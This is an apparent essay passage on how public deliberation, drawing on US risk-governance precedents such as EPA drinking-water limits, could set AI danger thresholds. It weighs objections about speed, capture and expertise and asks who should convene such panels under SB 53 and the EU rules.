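Thirteen years after the US National Research Council published the Red Book, another of its committees concluded in *Understanding Risk* (1996) that officials too often just told the public about a risk after experts had finished studying it. The committee proposed that affected people help decide what to study. Deliberation would shape the questions for analysis, the results would inform further deliberation, and this would repeat for as long as the decision required. Experts would still be responsible for the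 quality of the science, but a good analysis of the wrong question would count as a failure.

Drinking water limits are one example of how this can work. Chlorine kills germs but leaves by-products that may cause cancer, so limiting one danger can increase the other. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency brought water companies, state officials, and environmental and health groups together to negotiate new limits. They agreed to lower the limit for one group of by-products from 100 to 80 micrograms per litre, and on what data to collect before deciding on a stricter second stage. They had to agree on a number even though the evidence could not determine how to weigh infections against cancers.

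None of the AI thresholds described so far came from a comparable process, and there is no well-known case from 2025 or 2026 in which a public panel or an affected group helped to set one. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks hardly mention asking outsiders how much risk to accept. The EU's Code of Practice came closer, since nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on its drafts. But they did not set a threshold, because the Code lets each signatory define its own risk levels.

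Smaller exercises may exist, but they do not always ask much of participants. *The thick and thin of public involvement* (Tennison, 2025) distinguishes "thin" involvement, which collects people's surface-level instincts, from "thick" involvement, which requires thought and can change what participants think. (This use of "thick" is unrelated to thick concepts.) If a company asked a million users to click on the level of risk they preferred, the involvement would be thin, and the company would learn little about what users would accept after hearing the arguments.

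### Four objections

Critics can reasonably object that this process is too slow. The water agreement became a final rule only in 1998, about six years after talks began, while open models have recently trailed the leading closed ones by months. If a panel took six years to list dangerous hacking abilities, its list would describe obsolete software.

People's values change more slowly than models do. For a given set of safeguards, a panel could decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger, and testers could apply that ratio to each new model for years. The panel would need to meet again only when the consequences of a false alarm changed, for example because the "dangerous" label began to keep models off the market.

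Interest groups could also capture the process. Alexandrova and Fabian cite research on citizen science projects that served as public relations for the people who started them, and they admit there is no simple fix. Companies could afford to send a well-briefed delegate to every meeting, while a nurse would have to take time off work. But ordinary legislation has the same problem. A California Assembly committee recorded in its analysis of SB 53 that the trade group TechNet would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. A panel that pays its members and chooses them by lottery may be harder to capture than a legislature.

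Unequal expertise is a harder problem. Few members of the public can judge whether a benchmark represents real attacks, and security rules may prevent testers from showing them the evidence. Someone who controls which facts a panel hears can influence what it decides. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that lay involvement may compromise a measure's technical quality, but they also criticize giving statisticians the last word, as health research often does. Statisticians can drop a question that patients consider crucial because it has the wrong statistical properties. A panel on AI could avoid some of the difficulty by choosing the harms itself and leaving the choice of tests to specialists, though it would still have to trust their account of which tests fit which harms.

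The last worry is that people will use the presence of values as an excuse to ignore evidence. An executive who dislikes a trial result could say that the trial proves nothing because "meaningful" is a value judgement. Alexandrova sensibly argues that once people have made their value decisions about measures, methods and the evidence they require, values should play no further part in deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. The executive may argue for a different limit before the trial, but if he asks for one after seeing the result, the company should apply the old limit to this trial and consider the new one for the next.

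### Who runs the procedure

Each of these methods gives power to whoever runs it, so people who disagree about centralized control of AI will also disagree about who should define the terms.

A statutory number gives power to whoever can change it. California's Department of Technology reviews some of SB 53's definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission's power makes it easier to keep up with the technology, but harder for voters to see who changed the threshold.

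A redesigned concept of AI safety would spread through decisions by journals, funders and laboratories, since no one can enact it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask laboratories to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The process would be only partly decentralized, because much of the field's work takes place in a few companies, which could adopt just the parts of the concept that suit them.

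Whoever convenes a panel chooses its members or the method for selecting them. Turn2us recruited its own clients and staff, which caused little concern because the charity wanted to find out whether it was helping. If OpenAI convened a panel on its own thresholds, outsiders would want to know how it chose the members. If a government convened a panel on its own AI project, people who feared the project would want to know the same thing but would have fewer places to raise the question.

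Several independent panels would spread this power more widely, and that would work well for some decisions. Hospitals in one country, for example, could accept a diagnostic system that hospitals in another refused. But a model whose weights are published in one country is available in every country. If ten countries each convened a careful panel, and nine judged a model too dangerous to release but the tenth allowed it, criminals in all ten could download it. The nine could prevent this only by persuading the tenth or by accepting a common authority over the threshold. People who want to keep control of AI dispersed would then have to choose between a central decision about what "dangerous" means and the most permissive country's definition.
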